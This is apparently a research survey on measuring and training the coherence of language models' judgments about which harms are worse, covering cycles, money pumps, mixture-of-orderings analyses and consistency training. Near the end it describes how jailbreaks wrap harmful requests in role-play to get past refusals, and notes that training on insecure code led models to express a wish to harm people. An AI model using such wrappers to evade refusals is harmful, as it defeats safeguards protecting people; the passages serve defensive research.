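*Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) recounts the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of someone choosing between careers in law and philosophy. The person prefers neither career but isn't indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, a small improvement to one career would settle the choice, but it doesn't.

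The same reasoning works for harms. Suppose a judge compares the theft of a month's wages with a lie that costs someone a job, and finds neither worse. Now suppose the thief takes another $10. The larger theft is worse than the original one, but the judge still doesn't find it worse than the lie. If the original theft and the lie were equally bad, the larger theft would be worse than the lie. So the judge doesn't find the original theft and the lie equally bad.

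Joseph Raz regards this pattern as the mark of incommensurability. Chang thinks the two options are on a par. *Hard Choices Made Harder* describes parity as a fourth relation between values that isn't transitive. On either view, the judge has no answer to give when a tester insists on one.

| Pair | Judge's own view | Answer under forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| theft or lie | neither is worse | the theft |
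| lie or theft plus $10 | neither is worse | the lie |
| theft plus $10 or theft | the larger theft is worse | the larger theft |

The last column is a cycle, but the judge has not contradicted themselves. They believed only the last answer and gave the other two because the tester required a choice. If they settle the first two pairs by flipping coins, they will produce this cycle a quarter of the time. They will also seem to judge the theft less bad after the thief takes more, which is the kind of reversal the ladder tests are meant to detect.

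A tester can reduce this problem by allowing the answer "neither is worse, but they aren't equal", since "equally bad" would mean a tie. The tester can also distinguish these two cases by increasing the amount stolen. If the theft and the lie are tied, any noticeable increase should make the theft worse. If neither is worse but they aren't equal, the probability of choosing the theft as worse may stay near 50% over a wide range of amounts before it rises. It would also stay near 50% for a model that ignores the amount, so the tester should check that the model judges the larger theft worse than the smaller one.

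*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raises a puzzle about such gaps when the outcome is uncertain. In a version with harms, a hidden coin flip has determined which of two buttons causes the theft and which causes the lie. The left button also costs somebody $10. Pressing it seems worse, because each button has the same chance of causing either harm and the left one adds a loss. But anyone who saw the coin would compare the theft and the $10 loss with the lie, or the lie and the $10 loss with the theft, and in either case would find neither option worse.

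Hare favours the first line of reasoning. His own puzzle concerns two prizes, and the "sugar" is a small bonus attached to one of them. If he is right, a judge with no verdict on the theft and the lie must still judge the left button worse. A tester would then be able to find mistakes even in a judge who leaves some harms unranked.

### Can enough headaches outweigh a death?

Many people think that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is about pain. A television technician is pinned under fallen equipment and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match to a huge audience. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

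A judge who puts limits on adding up small harms can easily end up with a cycle:

- 100 lost legs are worse than one death
- 10,000 broken arms are worse than 100 lost legs
- 10 million headaches are worse than 10,000 broken arms
- one death is worse than 10 million headaches

The structure is the same as in the headache series, with the number of victims in place of duration. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as enough victims of a slightly milder harm can always outweigh the harm before it.

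One reply is to accept that enough headaches are worse than a death. Alastair Norcross, whom Pummer lists among the sceptics about large-number intuitions, takes this view. Everyday risks lend it some support. If 10 million people drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, each with a one-in-10-million risk of a fatal crash, the expected number of deaths is one, yet few people would call the trips wrong. But each driver accepts the risk for their own benefit, so letting one identified person die to spare others a headache may be different.

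A judge can also keep the limit and let the verdict depend on which options are available. On this view, a harm counts against a more serious one only if it is serious enough by comparison. Suppose headaches count against broken arms but not against lost legs. Given a choice between preventing the 10 million headaches and the 10,000 broken arms, the judge prevents the headaches. If preventing the 100 lost legs becomes a third option, the headaches no longer count. The broken arms outweigh the lost legs, so the judge now prevents the broken arms. Adding an option that the judge doesn't choose changes which of the other two they prevent.

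This breaks a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a comparison between two options doesn't depend on a third. Breaking it is easier to defend when deciding whom to help than when judging which outcome is worse. A judge might consider the headaches worse in total but still prevent the death, because nobody with a headache has as strong a claim to help as the person who would die. A tester shouldn't treat those two answers as a contradiction.

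### When the options change what an act means

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that the options on offer can change the meaning of a choice. A polite guest may leave the last apple in a bowl but take one when there are two. Similarly, breaking a trapped climber's arm to free them may be justified if the only alternative is to let them die, but not if rescuers will arrive in ten minutes.

This kind of dependence can make preferences look cyclic. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying home instead of going to the mountains would be cowardly. The apparent cycle goes away if we count "staying at home" and "staying at home out of cowardice" as different outcomes.

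However, the same move can remove any cycle. Suppose a model judges the theft worse than the lie, the lie worse than the short fracture, and the short fracture worse than the theft. Someone defending the model could relabel the harms as "the theft when the alternative is the lie", "the theft when the alternative is the fracture", and so on. The three pairs would then contain six different outcomes, so no pattern of answers could form a cycle and transitivity would become untestable.

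According to Gustafsson, Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson objects that two outcomes may be so different that no preference between them is rational, yet they should still count as different. He would treat outcomes as the same only if a rational person must be indifferent between them. Under either rule, cowardice can justify distinguishing two outcomes, but the mere presence of another option can't.

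Both rules rely on a view of what it is reasonable to care about, much as a test of invariance relies on a list of morally irrelevant features. A tester should decide which differences count before seeing the results. If someone defends a model's cycle by citing a hidden difference, the tester can write that difference into the descriptions and ask the model again. For example, if cowardice explains the verdict on staying at home, the verdict should change when the description says the person is staying to look after a sick child.

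### The money pump, trade by trade

In the simple money pump, a planner follows the cyclic verdicts on the three targets (A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than A). The planner switches from A to B, then to C, then pays $10 to switch back to A.

A planner who knows the whole sequence can avoid this. They foresee that they would accept the last offer, so switching from B to C would mean ending up with A and paying the fee. They judge A worse than B, so they keep B and pay nothing.

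Gustafsson therefore uses another sequence, the Upfront Money Pump. The planner again starts with A and knows all the offers in advance. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

| Offer | If the planner accepts | If the planner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | strike A and pay $10 | receive offer 2 |
| 2 | strike C and pay nothing | receive offer 3 |
| 3 | strike B and pay nothing | strike A and pay nothing |

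The planner works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 3, the choice is between B and A. The planner judges A worse, so they would accept B.
2. At offer 2, refusing therefore leads to B. The planner judges B worse than C, so they would accept C.
3. At offer 1, refusing therefore leads to C. The planner judges C worse than A, and still worse than A with a small fee, so they pay the $10.

The planner has paid to strike A, but could have struck A for free by refusing every offer. Foresight doesn't help, because the planner pays as a result of looking ahead. Gustafsson can make the total loss exceed $1 million by extending the sequence.

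Besides the cycle, the argument assumes that the planner is willing to pay at least a small amount to avoid a worse target, that each choice depends only on the options still available, and that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. Gustafsson also assumes that preferences are irrational if they force an irrational choice in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to make these offers.

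The best-known way to resist is to make a plan and stick to it. The planner could resolve to refuse every offer and keep A. Gustafsson replies that the planner would then be choosing A over B at offer 3 while still judging A worse. The planner could stop judging A worse, but then they would have given up the cycle to avoid the loss, which supports the argument.

The planner might instead care about not being exploited, and so treat "A after paying needlessly" as worse than simply having A and paying a fee. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake. The planner predicts that refusing the first offer would lead to C, so ending up with A for free was never realistic.

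Rachels thinks a rational person can know that one option is better than another and still refuse to trade for it when a third option is available. If so, the planner could refuse the first offer and pay nothing. Rachels's view conflicts with Gustafsson's assumption that a choice between two reachable results depends only on how the planner ranks those two. Pummer defends transitivity but also thinks this kind of argument for it fails.

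Rachels's reply is especially relevant to language models that only output verdicts on which of two harms is worse. A money pump works only if someone acts on the verdicts, so it is a stronger objection to models that make decisions.

Gustafsson also argues that gaps are irrational. Suppose someone faces the lie and finds neither it nor the theft worse. They may accept a switch to the theft, and then a switch back to the lie plus a $10 fee. They would have paid for nothing, but they could just as reasonably have refused the second switch, so this doesn't reliably exploit them. Gustafsson constructs a sequence that does force a payment, assuming that a rational person avoids any option that might leave them worse off than the alternative and can't leave them better off. His case against gaps has ten premises, while his case against cycles has six. A judge can reasonably accept the argument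 against cycles and reject the one against gaps.

### Which failures count against which judge

Scores should reflect these disagreements. A tester can report failures separately according to the premise needed to call each one a mistake.

| What the model does | Who should count it as a failure |
|---|---|
| Judges a broken arm less bad than the same injury with a shorter recovery, in a direct comparison | everyone |
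| Gives firm, opposite verdicts on one pair when only irrelevant wording changes | everyone |
| Declines to rank the theft and the lie | people who accept completeness |
| Forms a cycle when it has to choose between harms it would otherwise leave unranked | people who accept completeness |
| Forms a cycle of firm verdicts even when it may decline to choose | people who accept transitivity |
| Changes its choice between two harms when a third appears | people who accept the independence of irrelevant alternatives |

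None of the arguments for breaking the rules justifies the two failures that count against every judge. Rachels and Temkin allow different considerations to decide different comparisons, but when two versions of an injury differ only in recovery time, recovery time is the only consideration. A judge whose ranking has gaps may answer differently each time when asked about an unranked pair, but wouldn't give firm, opposite verdicts when allowed to decline.

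A philosophical defence also has to fit the cycle it is meant to excuse. The nine headaches make 36 pairs, and a model that reasons like Rachels should rank neighbouring headaches by duration and the extremes by intensity, even when the tester rewords the descriptions. If the cycles appear in different places after each rewording, the spectrum argument doesn't explain them. It also doesn't explain the cycle among the three targets, which don't form a series of gradual trade-offs between intensity and duration. A defender of that cycle would need to say which consideration changes from one pair to the next.

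## What a pattern of failures says about a model's values

A failed test may be due to chance, a badly written question, the prompt or the model's values. A tester should rule out the first three before concluding that the values are incoherent.

### Seven explanations of one cycle

Suppose a tester asks a model to compare the theft, the lie and the short fracture in pairs, using four wordings, both orders and 100 runs of each prompt, which gives 800 answers per pair. The model judges the theft worse than the lie 66% of the time, the lie worse than the fracture 63%, and the fracture worse than the theft 61%, which is a cycle. The last column shows what the tester finds at each check.

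| Explanation | What would point to it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | the majorities are within the margin of error of 50% | all are at least 11 points above 50%, and the margin is about 3.5 |
| Faulty item | a wording changes the moral facts, and the cycle depends on it | one wording is faulty, but without it the rates are 66%, 66% and 58% |
| Prompt bias | a majority changes with the order or with harmless rewording | all three majorities hold in both orders and all three remaining wordings |
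| A real gap in the ordering | the model often answers "neither is worse, but they aren't equal" when allowed to | it gives this answer 6% of the time |
| Several orderings | full rankings fall into a few types that together reproduce the pairwise rates | three rankings make up 92% of replies |
| Contested values learned from human text | the rankings are as common in the model as among people | the top ranking has 37% of the model's replies and 70% of people's |
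| No stable values | the mix of rankings changes unpredictably with new wordings and contexts | every share stays within five points |

The checks should run in this order, because a faulty question or a position bias could produce any of the later patterns.

To find the faulty wording, the tester can use a correction from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. It subtracts the variation that chance alone would produce:

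$$\text{variance due to wording} = s^2 - \frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the rates across wordings, $\bar{p}$ is their average and $n$ is the number of answers per wording. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. Suppose the four wordings put the fracture above the theft 57%, 58%, 59% and 70% of the time, with 200 answers each. The variance due to wording is 0.0037 − 0.0012 = 0.0025, which is a standard deviation of five percentage points. A reviewer who hasn't seen the verdicts then notices that the fourth wording calls the driver drunk. Without that wording, the rates differ by less than chance would usually produce.

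The remaining rates add up to 190%, below the 200% limit for a mixture of rankings. For example, a model could use the ranking theft-lie-fracture 40% of the time, lie-fracture-theft 30% of the time, and fracture-theft-lie 30% of the time. If it also chose at random between the two options in one answer out of five, it would produce rates of 66%, 66% and 58%. A cycle of three 90% majorities would add up to 270%, so no mixture could explain it.

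To test this explanation, the tester asks for a full ranking in each reply, shuffling the list every time. The three rankings appear in 37%, 28% and 27% of replies. The tester should conclude that this model has a stable mixture of rankings. The model's proportions differ from those found among people, though it may still have learned all three rankings from human text.

### Testing for a single noisy ordering

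Chawla and colleagues looked for several orderings on a much larger scale in September 2026. The seven open-weight models compared jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, in addition to answering Moral Machine dilemmas about a runaway car. Each task had 50 items, which made 1,225 pairs.

The test first orders the items by how often the model picks each one against all the others. For three items in that order, the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity is

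$$\max\big(\max(P_{xy}, P_{yz}) - P_{xz},\ 0\big).$$

For example, if the model picks $x$ over $y$ 70% of the time, $y$ over $z$ 80% and $x$ over $z$ 65%, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

Some shortfall will occur by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fitted a curve that turns the gap between two items' average rates into a choice probability. The curve never falls as the gap grows, but it can otherwise take any shape. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average simulated shortfall with the real one. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task.

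It also exceeded chance in all eight combinations of wording and order, for each of the 27 pairings of model and task in their table. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. The smallest excess is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

The test rules out a single ordering only if every item has the same amount of noise. Suppose the theft always has a severity of 2 and the lie a severity of 1, while the fracture averages 0 but varies with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because its description is vague. The theft is then judged worse than the lie 100% of the time, the lie worse than the fracture 69% of the time, and the theft worse than the fracture 84% of the time. The last rate falls 16 points short of the first, even though one set of average scores explains all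 three. Chawla and colleagues treat their test as ruling out the Thurstone model, but it does so only if all the variances are equal. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't refute their model.

### Counting the orderings

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry scales:

$$P_{xy} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{x,k}-s_{y,k})}}\right].$$

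For each comparison, the model draws scale $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. It then flips a coin with probability $\alpha_k$, and otherwise chooses according to the two items' scores on that scale. The effective number of orderings is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right),$$

which is 1 if a single scale has all the weight and 5 if five scales share it equally. Human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas split into scales with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of 2.57.

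In the table, "excess" is the typical shortfall beyond chance on the Moral Machine, in percentage points. The other columns give effective numbers of orderings. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

| Source of answers | Moral Machine | Excess | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
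| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 3.9 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| People | 2.57 | not reported | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

Some of the orderings make moral sense. The main human ordering protects children and pregnant women, and Gemma 4's single ordering resembles it, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The second human ordering protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 3's orderings are harder to interpret. One spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

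The researchers also left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the model's choices on them. The mixture matched or beat a single scale in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

### Evidence against the mixture

Something other than a mixture of orderings must be causing at least some of the shortfalls, because models with more orderings don't generally have larger shortfalls. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 has one ordering and an excess of 3.3 points, while GPT-OSS has 3.86 orderings and an excess of only 2.6 points. On half-lives, OLMo has one ordering but the largest excess of any model in the table of results, at 7.7 points.

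The predictions also don't always support the extra orderings. The mixture predicted little or no better than a single scale on jokes and city populations. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models having close to one ordering on those tasks, but their figures show about two or more for several models on each task. Extra orderings that don't improve predictions may only fit quirks in the data.

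DeepSeek's 4.89 is also close to the maximum of five. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, so 4.89 is better read as "many orderings" than as a precise count.

The factual tasks show that a model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek ranks Denver as the third-largest American city on two scales with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st on its main scale. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A tester can detect the confusion by looking up the populations, but two orderings of harms could reflect either two moral outlooks or two misreadings of the same description.

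There is still no independent evidence for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues suggest checking whether the orderings correspond to different reasons in the models' written reasoning, and they acknowledge that correlated errors could produce the same pattern. In the earlier test by Wasson and colleagues, most sets of verdicts didn't fit a mixture, which is direct evidence against mixtures, although that test was very strict.

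### Do larger models have more coherent values?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that values emerge in language models and become more coherent as the models grow. If so, a model may fail a test only because it is too small. Results from the two Gemma models seem to support this, because the larger one has fewer orderings and a smaller excess on the Moral Machine. But the larger model is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the cause.

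*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) found that agreement with a reference set of preferences rose from 62.5% in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model to about 77% in the 7-billion-parameter version. The larger model's preferences were closer to the reference but not necessarily more consistent with one another, since a model could rank everything coherently and still disagree with the reference on every pair.

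The ladder results are evidence against coherence increasing steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more monotonic than GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make values more coherent, but they didn't test this directly.

Libert and colleagues also found serious failures in nine frontier models acting as agents. In one scenario, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers tested five paraphrases at each of five levels of harm, running each combination 100 times. Across this and two other scenarios, paraphrasing alone changed how often a model acted by 99 percentage points in the worst case, and no model was coherent in all three. Three scenarios are a small sample, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim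 that size alone will produce coherent values. Larger models probably get the broad order right more often, which is mostly what Mazeika and colleagues measured with their varied outcomes.

### One character or many?

A language model first learns to predict text by many writers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this teaches it to simulate many characters, and that post-training, which turns the model into a chatbot, refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a question about harm tests the Assistant's values, and an incoherent answer may mean that the Assistant is poorly defined or that the model is simulating a different character.

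Their best evidence is how training generalises. Models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code, presumably because following the request doesn't suggest a malicious character. So models seem to learn what sort of character would write the answer, as well as the answer itself.

Other accounts differ on how unified the Assistant is. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes post-training as giving the Assistant more weight without removing the other characters, which fits a mixture of value orderings with one dominant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the possibility that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, leaving it with a patchwork of values. A model with such values could rank injuries consistently but contradict itself when it compares an injury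 with a lie. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that post-training makes models better at distinguishing acting from only reading text, so it may do more than select a character.

A tester could check the persona explanation by describing one character in detail and repeating the pairwise questions. If the model had been switching characters, the effective number of orderings should fall towards one. Switching characters wouldn't explain every failure, though. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike any person or fictional character would count against their view, and they are unsure how complete it is. When Llama 4 reversed its verdicts because the options swapped places, it was probably responding to the format of the question, since it's hard to imagine a character who thinks an act is worse because it comes first.

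### Does post-training make values more coherent?

The persona view suggests that post-training should make judgments more coherent, but the evidence is mixed. The GLM base model scored far lower on the ladders than its chatbot version, though the researchers scored the two differently. *Pairwise Reference Alignment* found that instruction-tuned models agreed with the reference more often than base models of the same size, and the difference was clearer in larger models. But all the transitivity violations in the Llama gambling study came from chatbot versions, and Cheung and colleagues traced the bias towards "no" to chatbot training.

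*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that instruction tuning shifts models in different directions when a cultural norm conflicts with a person's own preference. Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, became more likely to allow the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. Post-training therefore doesn't give every model the same priorities, and there's little reason to expect it to affect their coherence in the same way.

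A more basic problem with many of these comparisons is that a base model may fail a test because it can't follow the instructions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) checked for this by mixing thirty real texts with thirty made of shuffled words and seeing whether models rated the real ones higher. The researchers concluded that small base models couldn't do the judging task, so comparing them with chatbot versions couldn't isolate the effect of post-training on preferences. For harms, a tester could first check that a base model reliably calls a massacre worse than a rude remark. If it can't, cycles in its rankings aren't evidence about its values.

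### Copying human disagreement

The ladder results offer only weak support for Ajayi and colleagues' suggestion that models reproduce human disagreement, because so few ladders concern disputed topics. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by comparing models with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit. Each model was asked about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, so a model that reproduced human disagreement would split 60 to 40 where people did. The models matched people well only when people mostly agreed. In the most divided cases, the GPT models' rate of calling the behaviour acceptable differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

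The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. So the models seem to have learned popular moral ideas from people without reproducing the range of human views.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) found the opposite pattern in relationship advice. The gap between models and people in advising someone to leave a partner grew from 0.17 when at least half of the comments favoured leaving to 0.34 when at least 80% did. The two results may differ because judging someone's behaviour is easier than telling them to end a relationship, and post-training may make models cautious about such advice. Neither result looks like faithful copying. Base models might copy human disagreement that post-training then flattens, so a tester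 would need to run the same comparison before and after post-training.

### Right answers without moral competence

A model can also give acceptable answers for the wrong reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which requires only appropriate answers, from moral competence, which also requires the right reasons. A verdict that changes with the order of the options is evidence against competence, even if most people would accept either answer.

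Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to measuring competence. First, a model may only imitate moral reasoning, which they call the facsimile problem. Second, moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations. Third, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable one. This resembles the mixture of orderings, so a mixture could be evidence of missing competence as well as of pluralism.

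*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that three frontier models matched the majority human verdict on 88% to 89% of 500 moral questions but tended to cite different principles. On everyday moral questions, the overlap between the principles cited by a person and a model averaged 0.35, where 1 means identical lists, compared with 0.42 between two people. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to reflect how varied moral reasons are, so it is weak evidence that the models lack competence.

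Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that sceptics have underestimated the models. Earlier researchers had scored models' essays on dilemmas against philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves. Three frontier models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% in their essays. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81%, so the task barely separates strong models from weak ones. The results show that models can name the considerations that matter, but a model that names them can still base its verdict on an irrelevant detail.

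Libert and colleagues are much more pessimistic and conclude that current agents aren't yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to. Their competence score is stricter than it needs to be, because it penalises any model that acts about half the time, which a judge who finds two options on a par might reasonably do. The effects of paraphrasing are a more serious failure, since parity doesn't explain why a model acts almost every time under one harmless wording and almost never under another.

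### Passing without moral content

A model might pass every test by ranking harms by the prison term each usually brings. Prison terms give harms a fixed order, so the ranking would have no cycles. The model would also pass on monotonicity and invariance if prison terms rose at every step of the tested ladders and it identified the same offence in any wording.

A model that ranks harms by criminal sentence would place the colleague's lie at the bottom of the scale if lying to get someone fired isn't a crime. A tester could detect this shortcut by adding serious harms that are legal and minor acts that are crimes. If the model kept ranking by criminal sentence, the tester would know that it was tracking the law, even though its ordering was coherent. But this works only for shortcuts that the tester thinks of.

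## Training a model to judge harms coherently

A developer who finds cycles or reversals in a model's harm judgments can try to train them away. Most of the methods are forms of consistency training, which rewards a model for giving matching answers to related inputs, usually without correct answers to learn from. Researchers have developed these methods almost entirely on other judgments, and none of the methods has been used to train a model on an ordering of harms. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) came closest in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small model on moral dilemmas and halved its order flips, but its moral judgment did not improve.

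| Method | Rules it could enforce | What researchers have trained models on |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing contradictory comparisons | transitivity, and invariance to order and negation | comparisons of summaries |
| Matching answers or internal activations | invariance | factual questions, harmful requests and a few other problems |
| Penalties derived from theorems | transitivity and invariance | nothing yet |
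| Ladder scores as a reward | monotonicity | nothing yet |

### Repairing the comparisons

A developer can fix contradictory comparisons before training a model on them. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called REPAIR, which ranks the items and then replaces the original comparisons with those that the ranking implies.

Suppose a developer has five verdicts on the four harms:

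- the lasting fracture is worse than the lie
- the lasting fracture is worse than the theft
- the lie is worse than the theft
- the theft is worse than the short fracture
- the short fracture is worse than the lie

The last three form a cycle, and nobody has compared the two fractures. REPAIR counts a comparison as a win for the harm that someone judges worse. It gives each harm a win–loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons.

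| Harm | Wins | Losses | Win–loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| lasting fracture | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| short fracture | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| lie | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |
| theft | 1 | 2 | −1/3 |

The repaired data include the missing verdict that the lasting fracture is worse than the short one. The verdict on the theft and the short fracture is reversed, and the comparison between the lie and the theft is left out because they tie. The developer can then add a negated copy of each comparison, asking which harm is less bad, with the opposite answer. The model can be fine-tuned on the whole set.

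The new data contain no cycles, but the short fracture ranks second only because nobody compared it with the lasting fracture. Including that judgment would lower its rate to −1/3. Three harms would then tie, and the repaired data would contain no comparisons among them. When comparisons are sparse, the ranking can depend on which pairs people happened to judge.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on people's comparisons of summaries. These comparisons contained few contradictions, so the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels at random before repairing them. They then trained three copies of Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data. In the table, transitivity is the share of random groups of five summaries that the model judged without a cycle. Choosing by coin flip would give about 12%. The next two columns show how often the model's verdict stayed the same when the summaries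 swapped places, and how often it reversed when the question was reversed.

| Training data | Transitivity | Order | Negation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Repaired and negated comparisons | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and order came from training on the noisy comparisons. Repairing them added only about three percentage points to each, and some of that may be because the repaired set was twice as large. Negation improved only when the training data included negated questions, so a developer shouldn't expect training on one rule to fix another. Repairing the comparisons didn't bring the model closer to people's verdicts.

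A similar repair works on ratings. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which scores videos of robots, uses isotonic regression to edit scores so that they no longer conflict with pairwise choices. The earlier model rated the lie at 7 and the theft at 6 but picked the theft as worse. Isotonic regression would give both harms 6.5, which removes the reversal but leaves a tie.

### Matching the answer to a clean prompt

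Another approach uses the model's own answer to a plain question as the target for altered versions of the question. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method. For harms, it would work like this:

1. Ask the model whether the theft or the lie is worse, and record its reasoning and answer. Suppose it picks the lie.
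2. Add an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I think it's the theft, but I'm curious what you think."
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the altered question.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{altered prompt},\, y_{<t}),$$

where $y$ is the recorded response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss falls as the model gives the recorded response a higher probability. This enforces invariance. The cue should favour each harm equally often, or the model may learn to pick whichever harm the user didn't suggest.

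Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on factual questions in which the user suggested an answer. Before training, a wrong suggestion made the model 23 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. Training reduced this effect to 3 points, compared with 16 for a control model trained on its own answers to unaltered questions. The average effect of eight other biases fell from 43 points to 27, and to 38 in the control model. When the training prompts used one wording of the suggestion instead of many, the effect of the other biases fell by 20% instead of 37%.

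Training hardly changed order bias, which is a problem for pairwise verdicts on harms. When GPT-3.5 judged which of two responses was better, swapping their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues suggest that this bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no extra text for the model to ignore.

A developer could instead train on swapped pairs, but neither order can serve as the clean version. If a model always picks the first harm, using one order as the target would teach it an arbitrary verdict. It would be better to average the model's preference over both orders and train it towards that average in each. *FairJudge* (2026) describes rewarding an AI judge for verdicts that stay stable when the order, length or formatting of the answers changes. *ConsistRM* (2026) also rewards a judge for consistency, in both its answers and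 its written critiques, and needs no human labels. Both papers are about judging the quality of AI responses, not the severity of harms.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to one kind of harm judgment, whether a request is too harmful to answer. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing game, to get past a model's refusal. The researchers collected requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when jailbroken, then trained the model to refuse both versions. On one test, jailbreaks of Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 67.8% of the time before training and 2.9% after.

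The researchers kept only requests that the model had originally refused, because otherwise the training could have made it consistently unsafe. The result concerns only invariance. A model can refuse requests for a bomb plan and a burglar's manual in every wording without ranking one as more harmful than the other.

### Matching the model's internal activations

Irpan and colleagues also tried matching activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Their loss is

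$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\| h_{\theta,t,l}(\text{altered prompt}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2\right],$$

where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before training, which stay fixed. The loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations. It uses only the prompts, so the developer doesn't need to record any responses.

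Before training anything, the researchers copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the altered prompt. This raised the share of answers that resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%, which suggested that matching activations could work.

Irpan and colleagues matched activations only over the ending that both prompts share, because training was unstable when they matched every position. This method would work for the prompts in which Shaw and colleagues placed an unpleasant story before a moral question, because the whole question comes after the story and stays the same. It would work much less well for prompts with swapped options, because little of the text after the swap stays the same.

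The two methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by about the same amount, but their results on jailbreaks differed. The table shows averages over two tests of harmful requests and two tests of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
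| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

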